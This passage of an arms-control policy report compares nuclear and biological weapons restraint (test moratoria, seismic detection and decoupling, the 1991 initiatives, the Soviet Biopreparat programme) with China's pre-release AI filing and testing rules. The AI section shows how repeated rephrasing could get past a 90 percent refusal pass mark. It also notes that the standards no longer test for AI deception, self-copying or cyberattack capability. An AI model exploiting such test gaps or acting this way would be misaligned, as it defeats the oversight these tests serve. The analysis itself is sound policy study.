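The condition proved looser than Bush feared. President Bill Clinton used none of the 15 permitted tests. In July 1993, he extended the moratorium for as long as no other country tested. He extended it again even though China tested that October. China carried out seven tests from then through July 1996, and France carried out six in 1995 and 1996 before stopping for good. None of these tests could trigger the statute's final clause, which covered only tests after 30 September 1996.

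China announced its own moratorium in July 1996, immediately after its last acknowledged test. It had kept testing for nearly four years after the United States stopped, so American restraint alone probably did not persuade it to stop. China had tested far less than the United States and apparently wanted to finish its warhead designs before a treaty banned further tests. In September, both countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which has never entered into force.

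India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, which on a plain reading of the clause ended the American prohibition. As Congress was about to restate the clause in a defence bill, the Washington Times (2025) made the same point about North Korea's six tests between 2006 and 2017. The clause remains in the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons*, but something else must have kept the United States from testing since 1998.

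The moratoria have lasted partly because testing became easier to give up. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump's Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025) counts 2,056 nuclear tests worldwide, 1,030 of them by the United States. The country now spends about $25 billion a year maintaining its arsenal with simulations, lasers and experiments that produce no self-sustaining chain reaction. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* argues that the United States has perhaps the most to lose if full-scale testing returns. Signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty also created an expectation of restraint, so the years since 1996 are not purely an example of coordination without an agreement.

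The clause has flaws that would carry over to an AI rule modelled on it. A test by North Korea counts as much as one by Russia, and a single test lifts the ban permanently. The clause also doesn't specify who decides whether a test has happened.

### How monitoring makes restraint visible

An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake happens when rock slips along a fault. The two produce different mixtures of seismic waves, so analysts can tell them apart if the signal is strong enough. The CTBT's monitoring system also records sound waves in the air and oceans, and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases that may leak from a test.

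Seismologists relate magnitude to yield for explosions at the old Soviet test site in Kazakhstan by the formula m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀Y, where m is the seismic magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. A test at the 150-kiloton limit of the 1974 treaty would register about 6.1, and a 1-kiloton test about 4.5. The formula fits explosions in hard rock, and an explosion of the same yield in softer ground produces a weaker signal. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

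A country can hide a somewhat larger explosion by decoupling it. NNSA (2026), the US agency in charge of nuclear warheads, explains that the device goes off inside a large underground chamber, so much less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. In favourable conditions, this can weaken the seismic signal by a factor of about 70, or 1.85 units of magnitude. A 300-ton explosion would then register about 2.2 instead of 4.1, and more than a million earthquakes a year fall between magnitudes 2 and 3.

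A ban on nuclear tests of any size is the most natural limit, but also the hardest to monitor. The United States, Britain and France count any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction as a test, however small. This "zero-yield" standard depends on the kind of explosion rather than its size, as Schelling thought a tacit limit must. But seismometers can detect explosions only above a certain size, so they cannot confirm that a country has stopped testing entirely. Russia and China may also apply a looser standard, since the CTBT does not define a nuclear explosion.

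### American statements since October 2025

On 30 October 2025, on his way to meet Xi Jinping in South Korea, President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. The next day, he said he did not want the United States to be the only country that does not test, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). His energy secretary, Chris Wright, gave a milder interpretation, saying that the tests would involve "noncritical explosions", according to AFSA, the American diplomats' association. The Arms Control Association estimated that a contained underground test in Nevada would take at least 36 months to prepare.

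In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno (2026), the under secretary of state for arms control, gave a more serious explanation, telling a disarmament conference that "equal basis" referred to Russian and Chinese tests that breached their moratoria. He accused China of conducting a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020, concealing it by decoupling, and preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. According to SpaceWar, Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, said on 17 February that the United States would return to testing, but not with multi-megaton explosions in the atmosphere.

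The public evidence did not settle the accusation. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart that day, but the CTBT organisation said the data allowed no firm conclusion, according to NTD's *US Releases New Details on Alleged 2020 Chinese Nuclear Test*. No other government had confirmed the claim when PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) appeared that month. Singh's *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability* (2026) reports that China called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and an attempt to "fabricate excuses" for American tests.

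American officials now describe their restraint as conditional, and President Vladimir Putin has said that Russia would respond in kind to an American test. The moratorium therefore looks like mutual restraint under strain, but the United States kept abstaining for years after 2019, when the State Department first accused Russia of breaching the zero-yield standard. Either the American condition tolerated small violations, or the 2025 decision had other causes. A government that already wants to test can also use a rival's breach, real or alleged, as justification.

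Critics of resuming tests would rather improve monitoring. Kimball (2025) proposes technical talks among the five established nuclear powers on measures at former test sites that could resolve doubts about very small explosions. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, explains the case for testing by citing the accusations against Russia and China. Salem (2026), in *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*, reported Yeaw's August 2026 statement that suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume testing.

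As of early December 2026, the United States had announced no new nuclear explosion. On 30 September, NNSA set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the administration was pressing for reciprocal site visits with China. Both steps could make small tests easier to detect or rule out, but they would do less to address calls for testing that don't depend on what China does. For example, the defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey has called for tests to find out how well modern technology would withstand a nuclear attack (Bolt, 2026, *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing*).

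## The 1991 nuclear initiatives and the 1969 biological weapons renunciation

Other countries can detect an underground nuclear test because it shakes the ground, but they can detect very little from a warhead in a bunker or bacteria in a fermentation tank. Governments have nevertheless announced limits on such weapons without inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union did so for short-range nuclear weapons in 1991 and, more modestly, for the production of bomb material in 1964. The United States also gave up biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union later signed a treaty banning them while secretly expanding its own programme.

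### What Bush, Gorbachev and Yeltsin promised

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives mainly concerned tactical nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells, mines, torpedoes, bombs and short-range missiles for use on or near a battlefield. Earlier treaties had limited longer-range weapons but not these. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush phoned the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, shortly before announcing deep cuts on television. He said the United States would go ahead whatever the Soviet Union did, but suggested steps Soviet leaders could take in return.

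Gorbachev phoned back on 5 October with cuts that matched and in some cases exceeded the American ones, according to History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016). On 29 January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved, President Boris Yeltsin committed Russia to Gorbachev's pledges and added to them.

| Tactical weapons | United States, September 1991 | Soviet Union, October 1991 | Russia, January 1992 |
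|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells, mines and short-range ground-launched missiles | Destroy all warheads, including those abroad | Destroy all warheads | Also stop making them |
| Weapons on ships and attack submarines | Remove all, destroy many and store the rest | Remove all, destroy some and store the rest | Destroy a third |
| Air defence missiles | No pledge | Move warheads to central bases and destroy some | Destroy half |
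| Bombs and missiles for tactical aircraft | Keep the capability | Store them if the United States did the same | Destroy half |

*Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* (Corin) describes air-launched weapons as a capability that Bush chose to keep, but *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* (Sokov and Potter) lists a cut of about two-thirds in American gravity bombs.

Both leaders also took long-range bombers off alert and cancelled missile projects. Gorbachev promised to reduce Soviet strategic warheads to 5,000 rather than the 6,000 the START treaty allowed, and to take 503 intercontinental missiles off alert. A US assessment from that month, reproduced in The Black Vault's *Gorbachev’s Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*, noted that some of those missiles were already out of service.

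Nobody outside the two governments knows exactly how many tactical weapons they withdrew. Corin puts the total at perhaps 17,000, while Sokov and Potter put it at at least 25,000 and say that the two countries dismantled most of them. Much of the gap comes from uncertainty about the size of the Soviet stock in 1991. The Princeton researcher Joshua Handler, whose figures Corin reports, estimated that between 1991 and 2001 the American stock fell from 7,165 to 1,670 and the Soviet, later Russian, stock fell from between 15,000 and 21,700 to 3,590. Those figures imply a combined reduction of between about 16,900 and 23,600 weapons, and even the lower number is more than any nuclear arms treaty has achieved.

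### Why they did without a treaty

Bush avoided a treaty mainly to save time. The START treaty had taken nine years to negotiate, and the Soviet Union was falling apart. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991. Corin recounts that American intelligence noticed "anomalies" in the Soviet missile forces during the coup. Tactical weapons seemed especially vulnerable to theft. Sokov and Potter report that a nationalist movement in Azerbaijan had already tried to seize some. The Soviet army was withdrawing the weapons from most of the outlying republics but had not finished.

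Because they used parallel announcements, the two governments also did not have to agree on how to trade cuts in one kind of weapon for cuts in another, admit inspectors to storage sites or win a vote in the US Senate. Small groups could draft the announcements in secret. Sokov and Potter write that the State Department was not involved in the American decision until the last moment.

Gorbachev shared Bush's fear of losing control of the weapons. He also needed to save money and hoped to strengthen his standing with Bush as his power at home weakened. But he may not have wanted to rely on announcements alone. Sokov and Potter say he also proposed talks on a binding, verifiable treaty on tactical weapons, which the United States was not ready to begin. The Soviet Union collapsed before the idea went any further.

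### Promises that nobody verified

The initiatives gave neither side a right to count warheads, watch their destruction or visit storage sites. Public figures conflict even for a single American weapon. Corin cites an estimate that the United States promised to eliminate 850 warheads for its Lance missile, but government records show that it had dismantled 1,170 by 1997.

The two sides had no common starting figure, so they could not agree on how much Moscow had promised to cut. In November 1991, the CIA calculated in *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991) that Gorbachev's pledges would destroy almost 75 percent of Soviet tactical warheads, but it doubted that he could carry them out. In 2007, the general in charge of Russia's nuclear storage said that the pledges had required a cut of 64 percent and that Russia had cut 75 percent. Russia and NATO exchanged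 such percentages from 1997 but stopped after the Kosovo war in 1999.

The United States and Russia also disagreed about what "central storage" meant. American officials took it to mean sites far from the bases where missiles, ships and aircraft were deployed. According to Sokov and Potter, Russia took it to mean any site under the defence ministry's nuclear storage department, and many of those sites were at such bases. Russia could therefore claim to have kept its promise while storing warheads close to the ships that would carry them.

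The most serious dispute is over nuclear weapons for ground forces. The day after Gorbachev's speech, a Soviet deputy foreign minister told American officials that the cuts would leave no nuclear warheads for surface-to-surface missiles below intercontinental range. In 1999, Russia's Security Council reportedly approved a nuclear capability for the Iskander, a new short-range missile. In October 2004, Russia's foreign ministry described the initiatives as a goodwill gesture rather than an obligation, but in 2018 it said they remained relevant. The United States concluded in 2020 that Russia was not keeping all its promises, because it had retained nuclear-capable missiles for its ground forces. The United States based this finding mainly on its own intelligence and conceded that Russia had moved warheads into fewer sites and had probably made the cuts it declared.

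In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that Russia has about 1,794 tactical warheads, including roughly 232 for short- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles. They stress that these figures are uncertain because most of the missiles, ships and aircraft involved can also carry conventional weapons. If the estimates are right, Russia has broken its promise to eliminate warheads for short-range missiles but still has at least 88 percent fewer tactical weapons than the Soviet Union had in 1991.

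Washington has largely stopped pursuing the matter through its public compliance reports. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) has no chapter on the initiatives. It reserves the words "violation" and "compliance" for binding agreements and uses "adherence" for political promises, although the department considers similar factors in judging both. Russia regards tactical weapons as an offset to NATO's stronger conventional forces and has rejected American attempts to negotiate limits on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*.

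### Did each side's cuts cause the other's?

Sceptics argue that the two countries would have given up these weapons anyway. Corin reports that before the 1991 coup, the staff of General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had recommended scrapping nuclear artillery shells. They considered the shells expensive and unreliable, and more accurate conventional weapons had made them largely obsolete. The national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, had wanted to remove nuclear cruise missiles from ships since the mid-1980s. The Russian legislator Alexei Arbatov said in 1999 that Moscow would have retired the weapons it gave up anyway. The National Security Archive (2016) points out that Bush's plan took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier.

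Gorbachev's response is evidence of reciprocity because it came within eight days and covered nearly the same kinds of weapon. Bush also seems to have acted partly to get that response. Before the coup, civilian officials at the Pentagon had strongly opposed Powell's recommendation on artillery. Afterward, Bush worried most about the danger from Soviet warheads, which he could reduce only by persuading Gorbachev to withdraw them. His announcement gave Gorbachev a reason to do so quickly and a way to present the withdrawal at home as something other than a retreat.

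Both explanations could be right, since a government can want to discard a weapon and still wait for its rival to move first. Later events support the sceptics' view that the restraint was shallow. Russia carried out most of the cuts while the weapons were a burden. As its conventional forces weakened relative to NATO's, it came to value short-range nuclear missiles again and kept warheads for them. Downs and colleagues' argument about depth would lead us to expect this, because the promise broke down where keeping it meant giving up weapons Russia had come to value. The American announcement probably affected when and how openly Moscow acted more than which weapons it wanted to keep in the long run.

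Later American presidents found the method hard to repeat. In November 2001, George W. Bush offered to cut strategic weapons by two-thirds without a formal agreement, citing his father's initiatives. Russian President Vladimir Putin agreed to match the cuts but wanted a treaty, and they signed a very short one in 2002. In 2013, Barack Obama proposed a joint declaration lowering the limit on strategic warheads by about a third. Sokov and Potter report that Moscow refused to discuss lower limits unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons.

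### The production cuts of April 1964

Leaders had tried parallel announcements before, in the year after the Limited Test Ban Treaty. On 20 April 1964, after exchanging private messages, President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both announced cuts in the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. Johnson said his new reductions, together with earlier ones, would lower American plutonium production by 20 percent and enriched uranium production by 40 percent over four years. Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would stop building two large plutonium reactors and substantially reduce its production of uranium for weapons over several years. Britain said the next day that it was winding down its own military production. Khrushchev called the approach a policy of "mutual example".

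The United States gave up little, because it already had enough material for a very large arsenal. Johnson himself said he was bringing production into line with need. The United States stopped producing highly enriched uranium for weapons that year. The Soviet Union continued until the late 1980s, and its warhead stockpile grew for another two decades.

American intelligence had some means of checking the Soviet promises. Plants that extract plutonium from used reactor fuel release krypton-85, a radioactive gas that spreads through the atmosphere, so analysts could estimate total plutonium production by measuring the gas. Uranium was harder to track. The older enrichment method uses huge amounts of electricity, but the Soviet Union was switching to centrifuges, which use far less. A fall in electricity use could therefore have meant either lower production or more use of centrifuges.

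### Nixon's renunciation and the Soviet biological programme

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He extended the policy to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce, in February 1970. He did not ask the Soviet Union to do the same first.

A government review that year had cast doubt on the weapons' military value. Their effects were slow and depended on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Officials also worried that American research would help poorer countries acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In the payoff model, this was a case of harmony on the American side, because the United States had good reasons to give up the weapons regardless of what the Soviet Union did.

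The Biological Weapons Convention followed in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so it permits work on vaccines and protective equipment. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto and Russia has one now. Western governments accepted these terms partly because they thought that the weapons had little military value and that inspections could not reliably find them.

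The Soviet Union expanded its programme soon after signing. In the early 1970s, it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made drugs and vaccines but also developed weapons. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe a network of civilian and military laboratories with tens of thousands of staff. The staff worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases, and tried to make some of them resistant to antibiotics.

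American satellites could photograph the laboratories and a test range on an island in the Aral Sea, but the images could not show what was being produced inside. A fermentation tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and a factory can switch between them without changing its appearance. Even a serious accident did not settle the question. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The United States publicly raised its suspicions the next year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson was finally able to show that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

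Much better evidence came from people inside the programme. In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described its work. The United States and Britain privately confronted Gorbachev and obtained visits to several sites in January 1991. Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. That September, the three governments agreed on further visits, but the arrangement broke down before foreign inspectors could enter Russia's main military laboratories. The State Department still examines Russia's compliance with the convention in its 2025 report.

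Soviet officials also had trouble recognising American restraint, although the United States had destroyed its stocks openly and turned part of Fort Detrick, its main biological weapons research base, into a cancer laboratory. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were still making biological weapons until he toured their old facilities in December 1991. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff reported in 2000 that American intelligence may have encouraged this belief by using double agents to give Moscow false information about a secret programme.

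### The four checks applied

| Episode | Cost | Visibility | Awareness | Conditionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964: fissile material production | Weak | Partial | Pass | Not shown |
| 1969–92: biological weapons | Weak for the US, fail for the Soviet Union | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 1991–92: tactical nuclear weapons | Partial | Partial | Pass at first | Weak |

The 1991 initiatives receive a partial score for cost because they included some weapons that officials still wanted. For example, Sokov and Potter report that American military planners proposed to eliminate all tactical weapons at sea, but civilians at the Pentagon insisted on keeping many cruise missile warheads in storage.

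American restraint was largely unconditional. Bush promised to go ahead regardless of the Soviet response, and the United States finished its cuts in 2003. After a policy review in 2010, it also retired the stored cruise missile warheads, although American officials had publicly questioned Russia's record since 2004. The Trump administration set a clearer condition in 2018, when it proposed a new nuclear cruise missile for the navy. It said it might reconsider if Russia, among other things, returned to compliance with its arms control commitments and reduced its tactical arsenal. Russia did not do so, and Congress later required the Pentagon to develop the missile.

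The biological case shows how long cheating can go unproven. In the earlier free-riding example, restraint could survive even if a country took up to 13 periods to notice cheating and respond, as long as both countries cared a great deal about the future. If each period is a year, the United States took longer, since Pasechnik defected 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the convention. American restraint survived the delay because the United States had never made it depend on Soviet behaviour. Even after learning about Biopreparat, the United States did not resume making biological weapons.

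## What China requires before an AI service is released

In the weapons cases, governments promised to restrain their own armed forces and laboratories. China's AI rules bind companies instead, so their value as restraint depends on what a company has to do before it can launch a product. The main text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. These are departmental rules, which rank below statutes passed by China's legislature, but companies have to obey them.

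### Which services the rules cover

The Interim Measures apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, whether through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model. They exempt companies, universities and other organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory can therefore train a frontier model and use it for its own research without filing anything under the Measures. The Measures set no thresholds based on training compute or model capabilities.

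The main condition for release is in Article 17, which requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's survey of Chinese AI rules, traces both duties to 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. In 2023, rules on synthetic media extended algorithm filing to companies that supply the technology as well as those that run the service. The test is how much a service could influence the public, so a popular chatbot is clearly covered, but a specialised model used by a few biologists might not be.

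### How a company files

Article 17 mentions only algorithm filing, but the CAC also runs a national filing for generative AI services, often called model filing. For a company with its own model, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The company tests the model and its training data against a technical standard, or hires an outside assessor to do so.
2. It records whether the service meets each provision of the standard, attaches evidence and explains any failures.
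3. If the company did the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts sign the report.
4. The company applies through its local cyberspace office and gives officials accounts and API access so that they can run their own tests.
5. The CAC completes the filing at national level and publishes it. The company must then display the model's name and filing number in its product.

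The assessment and signature rules come from TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Carnegie scholar Matt Sheehan said in *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 ChinaTalk podcast, that companies had not, at least historically, had to give officials their models' weights (the trained parameters). Officials can therefore question a model much as a user would, but they can't examine its internals or retrain it to look for hidden abilities.

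The provider of an app that only calls a model someone else has filed follows a shorter process and registers with the local office. The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports 133 new national filings and 224 new local registrations in September and October 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) give earlier totals.

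| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC added 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 it added in all of 2025. These counts include small and specialised services, so they are weak evidence of how many frontier models officials have examined.

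Filing was slower at first. Sheehan recalled that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote the rules and worked through the first approvals. He said those approvals were essentially licences but have since become more like registrations. By February 2026, Beijing had cut its average filing time to two months and had 216 filed models, more than any other city, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

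Companies also don't file every version. Sheehan pointed out that DeepSeek and Alibaba have far fewer models in the filing system than on public platforms. The technical standard requires a company to have a procedure for repeating its own safety assessment after an important update. The developer may therefore be the only one to test a new version before release, even if it is much more capable than the one on file.

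After launch, a provider must stop illegal output, retrain the model to prevent it and report it to the authorities. It must also explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask. If the Cybersecurity Law and similar statutes set no penalty for a breach, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can order it to suspend the service if it refuses or the case is serious. For services based outside mainland China, the CAC can have other agencies take technical measures, which in practice means blocking the services. These powers all apply to services, and nothing in the Interim Measures lets the CAC halt a training run.

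### What the test measures

TC260 published its first test standard, TC260-003, in February 2024. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes it as a clear yardstick for the security assessment in Article 17. Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps most of the same numbers. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard. According to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, recommended standards aren't legally enforceable, but regulators and companies widely use them to judge compliance. The assessment is therefore mandatory, though the detailed method is formally only a reference.

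The standard lists 31 safety risks in five groups. A provider has to write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions with a minimum number for each risk.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions for each | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism or obscenity | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
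| Commercial violations, such as copying protected work or leaking trade secrets | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy, reputation or health | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| All groups | 31 | | 1,130 |

The provider can divide the remaining 870 questions as it likes. It then samples from this bank and two others, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer.

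| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks, checked by people | 1,000 | At least 90% | 100 |
| The same test, checked by software | 1,000 | At least 90% | 100 |
| Refusing questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 95% | 15 |
| Refusing questions it should answer | 300 | At most 5% | 15 |
| Training data free of illegal or "unhealthy" content, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% | 160 |

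A company must also use software to check at least 10 percent of its training data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must pass. It may not collect data from a source if more than 5 percent of the source's content is illegal or unhealthy.

The test for excessive refusal shows how closely the standard is tied to content control. The bank of questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects. A company therefore can't pass with a chatbot that refuses all political questions, because the model has to discuss these subjects acceptably.

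A 90 percent pass mark makes sense for that purpose. The sampled answers come from the model before any filter removes unacceptable text. Providers must also screen what users type, announce penalties for people who repeatedly enter illegal material, and employ staff to monitor the service. If an offensive answer still gets through, the provider can delete it and retrain the model, and the damage is usually limited.

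For catastrophic misuse, 100 failures in 1,000 would be far too many. If a model had a one in ten chance of giving useful help each time someone rephrased a request for weapons instructions, and the attempts were independent, 20 attempts would have about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once. Even a model that gave no unsafe answers to 1,000 randomly chosen questions could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level, and that could be enough for a determined attacker.

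Every failure also counts equally toward the pass marks. In a bank of 2,000 questions with 50 on terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 terrorism questions. A model could fail all 25, answer everything else well and still pass with 97.5 percent. It could pass the refusal test the same way. If a bank of 500 questions had the minimum of 20 on terrorism, a sample of 300 would contain about 12, and the standard allows 15 failures. Officials testing the model might well reject it, but the published pass marks wouldn't require them to.

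The questions also test only what a model will write. A test for frontier risk would have to measure what the model can do, for example by giving it tools and checking whether it can break into a network or copy itself to another computer. Sheehan said that the required tests did not cover cyberattacks as of July 2026.

### The warning that the new standard dropped

In the general provisions of its 2024 standard TC260-003, TC260 told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It also told them to focus on the risk that someone might use AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test, sample or pass mark for any of this.

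The 2025 national standard omits the passage, and its list of 31 risks doesn't mention weapons of mass destruction, malware or self-replication. A company could include questions about weapons under "endangering national security" or terrorism, but it doesn't have to. TC260's non-binding safety framework now covers these dangers. In the two years after the first standard, Chinese officials wrote more about frontier risk, but the test for release now mentions it less.

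The drafters of the national standard include companies whose own services are tested against it, such as Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei's cloud business, DeepSeek and MiniMax, as well as universities and state bodies. Their involvement probably made the standard more practical, but it also raises the selection problem that Downs and colleagues found in treaties, where parties tend to agree to rules they would mostly have followed anyway. The standard's English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought it unclear whether China could enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies were competing fiercely.

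### Rules added since 2025

Chinese agencies have since added rules for particular uses of AI. They differ a good deal in legal force.

| Rule | Start | Legal force | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Binding, with a mandatory standard | Mark AI-generated content |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Statute, without detailed duties on AI companies | The state must support AI and strengthen its supervision |
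| Ethics review measures | Spring 2026 | Binding, on a trial basis | Review AI projects before they proceed |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Guidance | Guide the development and use of agents |
| Measures on human-like AI | 15 July 2026 | Binding | Protect users of AI companions |

The labelling measures require AI-generated content to carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Distribution platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users when content is AI-generated. The technical details are in a mandatory standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), numbered GB 45438-2025. Labels help people recognise fakes, but they do not prevent someone from using a model to design a pathogen.

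The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. The law's new Article 20 requires the state to support AI innovation and to strengthen ethical governance, risk prevention and security supervision. The Legal 500 notes that the article gives later AI rules a basis in statute but does not itself create detailed obligations. An agency could cite it as authority for requiring tests for dangerous capabilities.

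The measures on human-like AI apply to services that offer continuous emotional interaction, and they address psychological harm rather than frontier risk. The final text bans virtual partners and family members for minors and requires parental consent for users under 14, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China. An earlier draft would have required a person to take over the conversation if a user seemed suicidal. The final text softened this, and the provider must now take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

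Agents are more relevant, since they could do damage that a chatbot can't. But the May 2026 document consists of guidelines, and the Legal 500 doesn't list it among the administrative measures that make up China's AI framework. In a separate 90-page report, TC260 identified 11 security threats from agents and proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. Most of the threats are practical, such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools, but the report also considers limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

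The ethics review measures may matter more for frontier development, because they apply before a project goes ahead. The industry ministry and nine other bodies published the final text on 2 April, according to the newsletter, although the Legal 500 lists it as in effect from March. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects or have an outside centre review them. Some projects, including highly autonomous systems for safety-critical uses, also need approval from outside experts. The measures could therefore cover research that the Interim Measures exempt. A frontier model not intended for safety-critical uses might still get only an internal review. Supporting standards for assessing the risks were still being prepared when the measures were published.

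### Progress towards an AI law

China has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for one in 2023, and the National People's Congress included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but neither has published a draft. Legal scholars have written three model laws. One, drafted by a team led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would create a dedicated AI regulator and require licences for high-risk activities.

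Zhou has also argued for a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of a particularly dangerous AI system. AI Safety in China reported the proposal in late 2025 and noted that Zhou had admitted Chinese lawyers disagree about whether a comprehensive law is needed. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued against such a law, saying that conditions were not ripe and that it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology.

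The government has since shown more urgency. In July, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, called for faster progress on the AI law, according to Merits & Tree. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidance in October. On 3 November, the planning agency again promised faster legislation, along with safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported. Such standards could cover training and internal use, which the Interim Measures leave out. These statements set priorities for officials but give companies no new legal duties.

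### Censorship or a release gate?

Sheehan's account supports the view that the filing system is mainly censorship. He called it burdensome and said it takes companies many hours of staff time, the overwhelming majority of it spent on political and social content. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, similarly found in November 2025 that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT gave loss of control over highly advanced AI a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger very severe but unlikely in the near term.

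Hogue-Spears argues in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that the system already gives Beijing most of what it would need to control a dangerous model. The government specifies the evidence, the company assembles it, and the product goes on sale after it clears the process. Regulators could add tests for cyber and autonomous capabilities to the existing filing, and conditions on who may use the model. Hogue-Spears overstates the state's role by describing the security assessment as the government's own, since the company can test itself. But a Chinese regulator would still start with a list of developers, a channel for test results and the power to suspend services.

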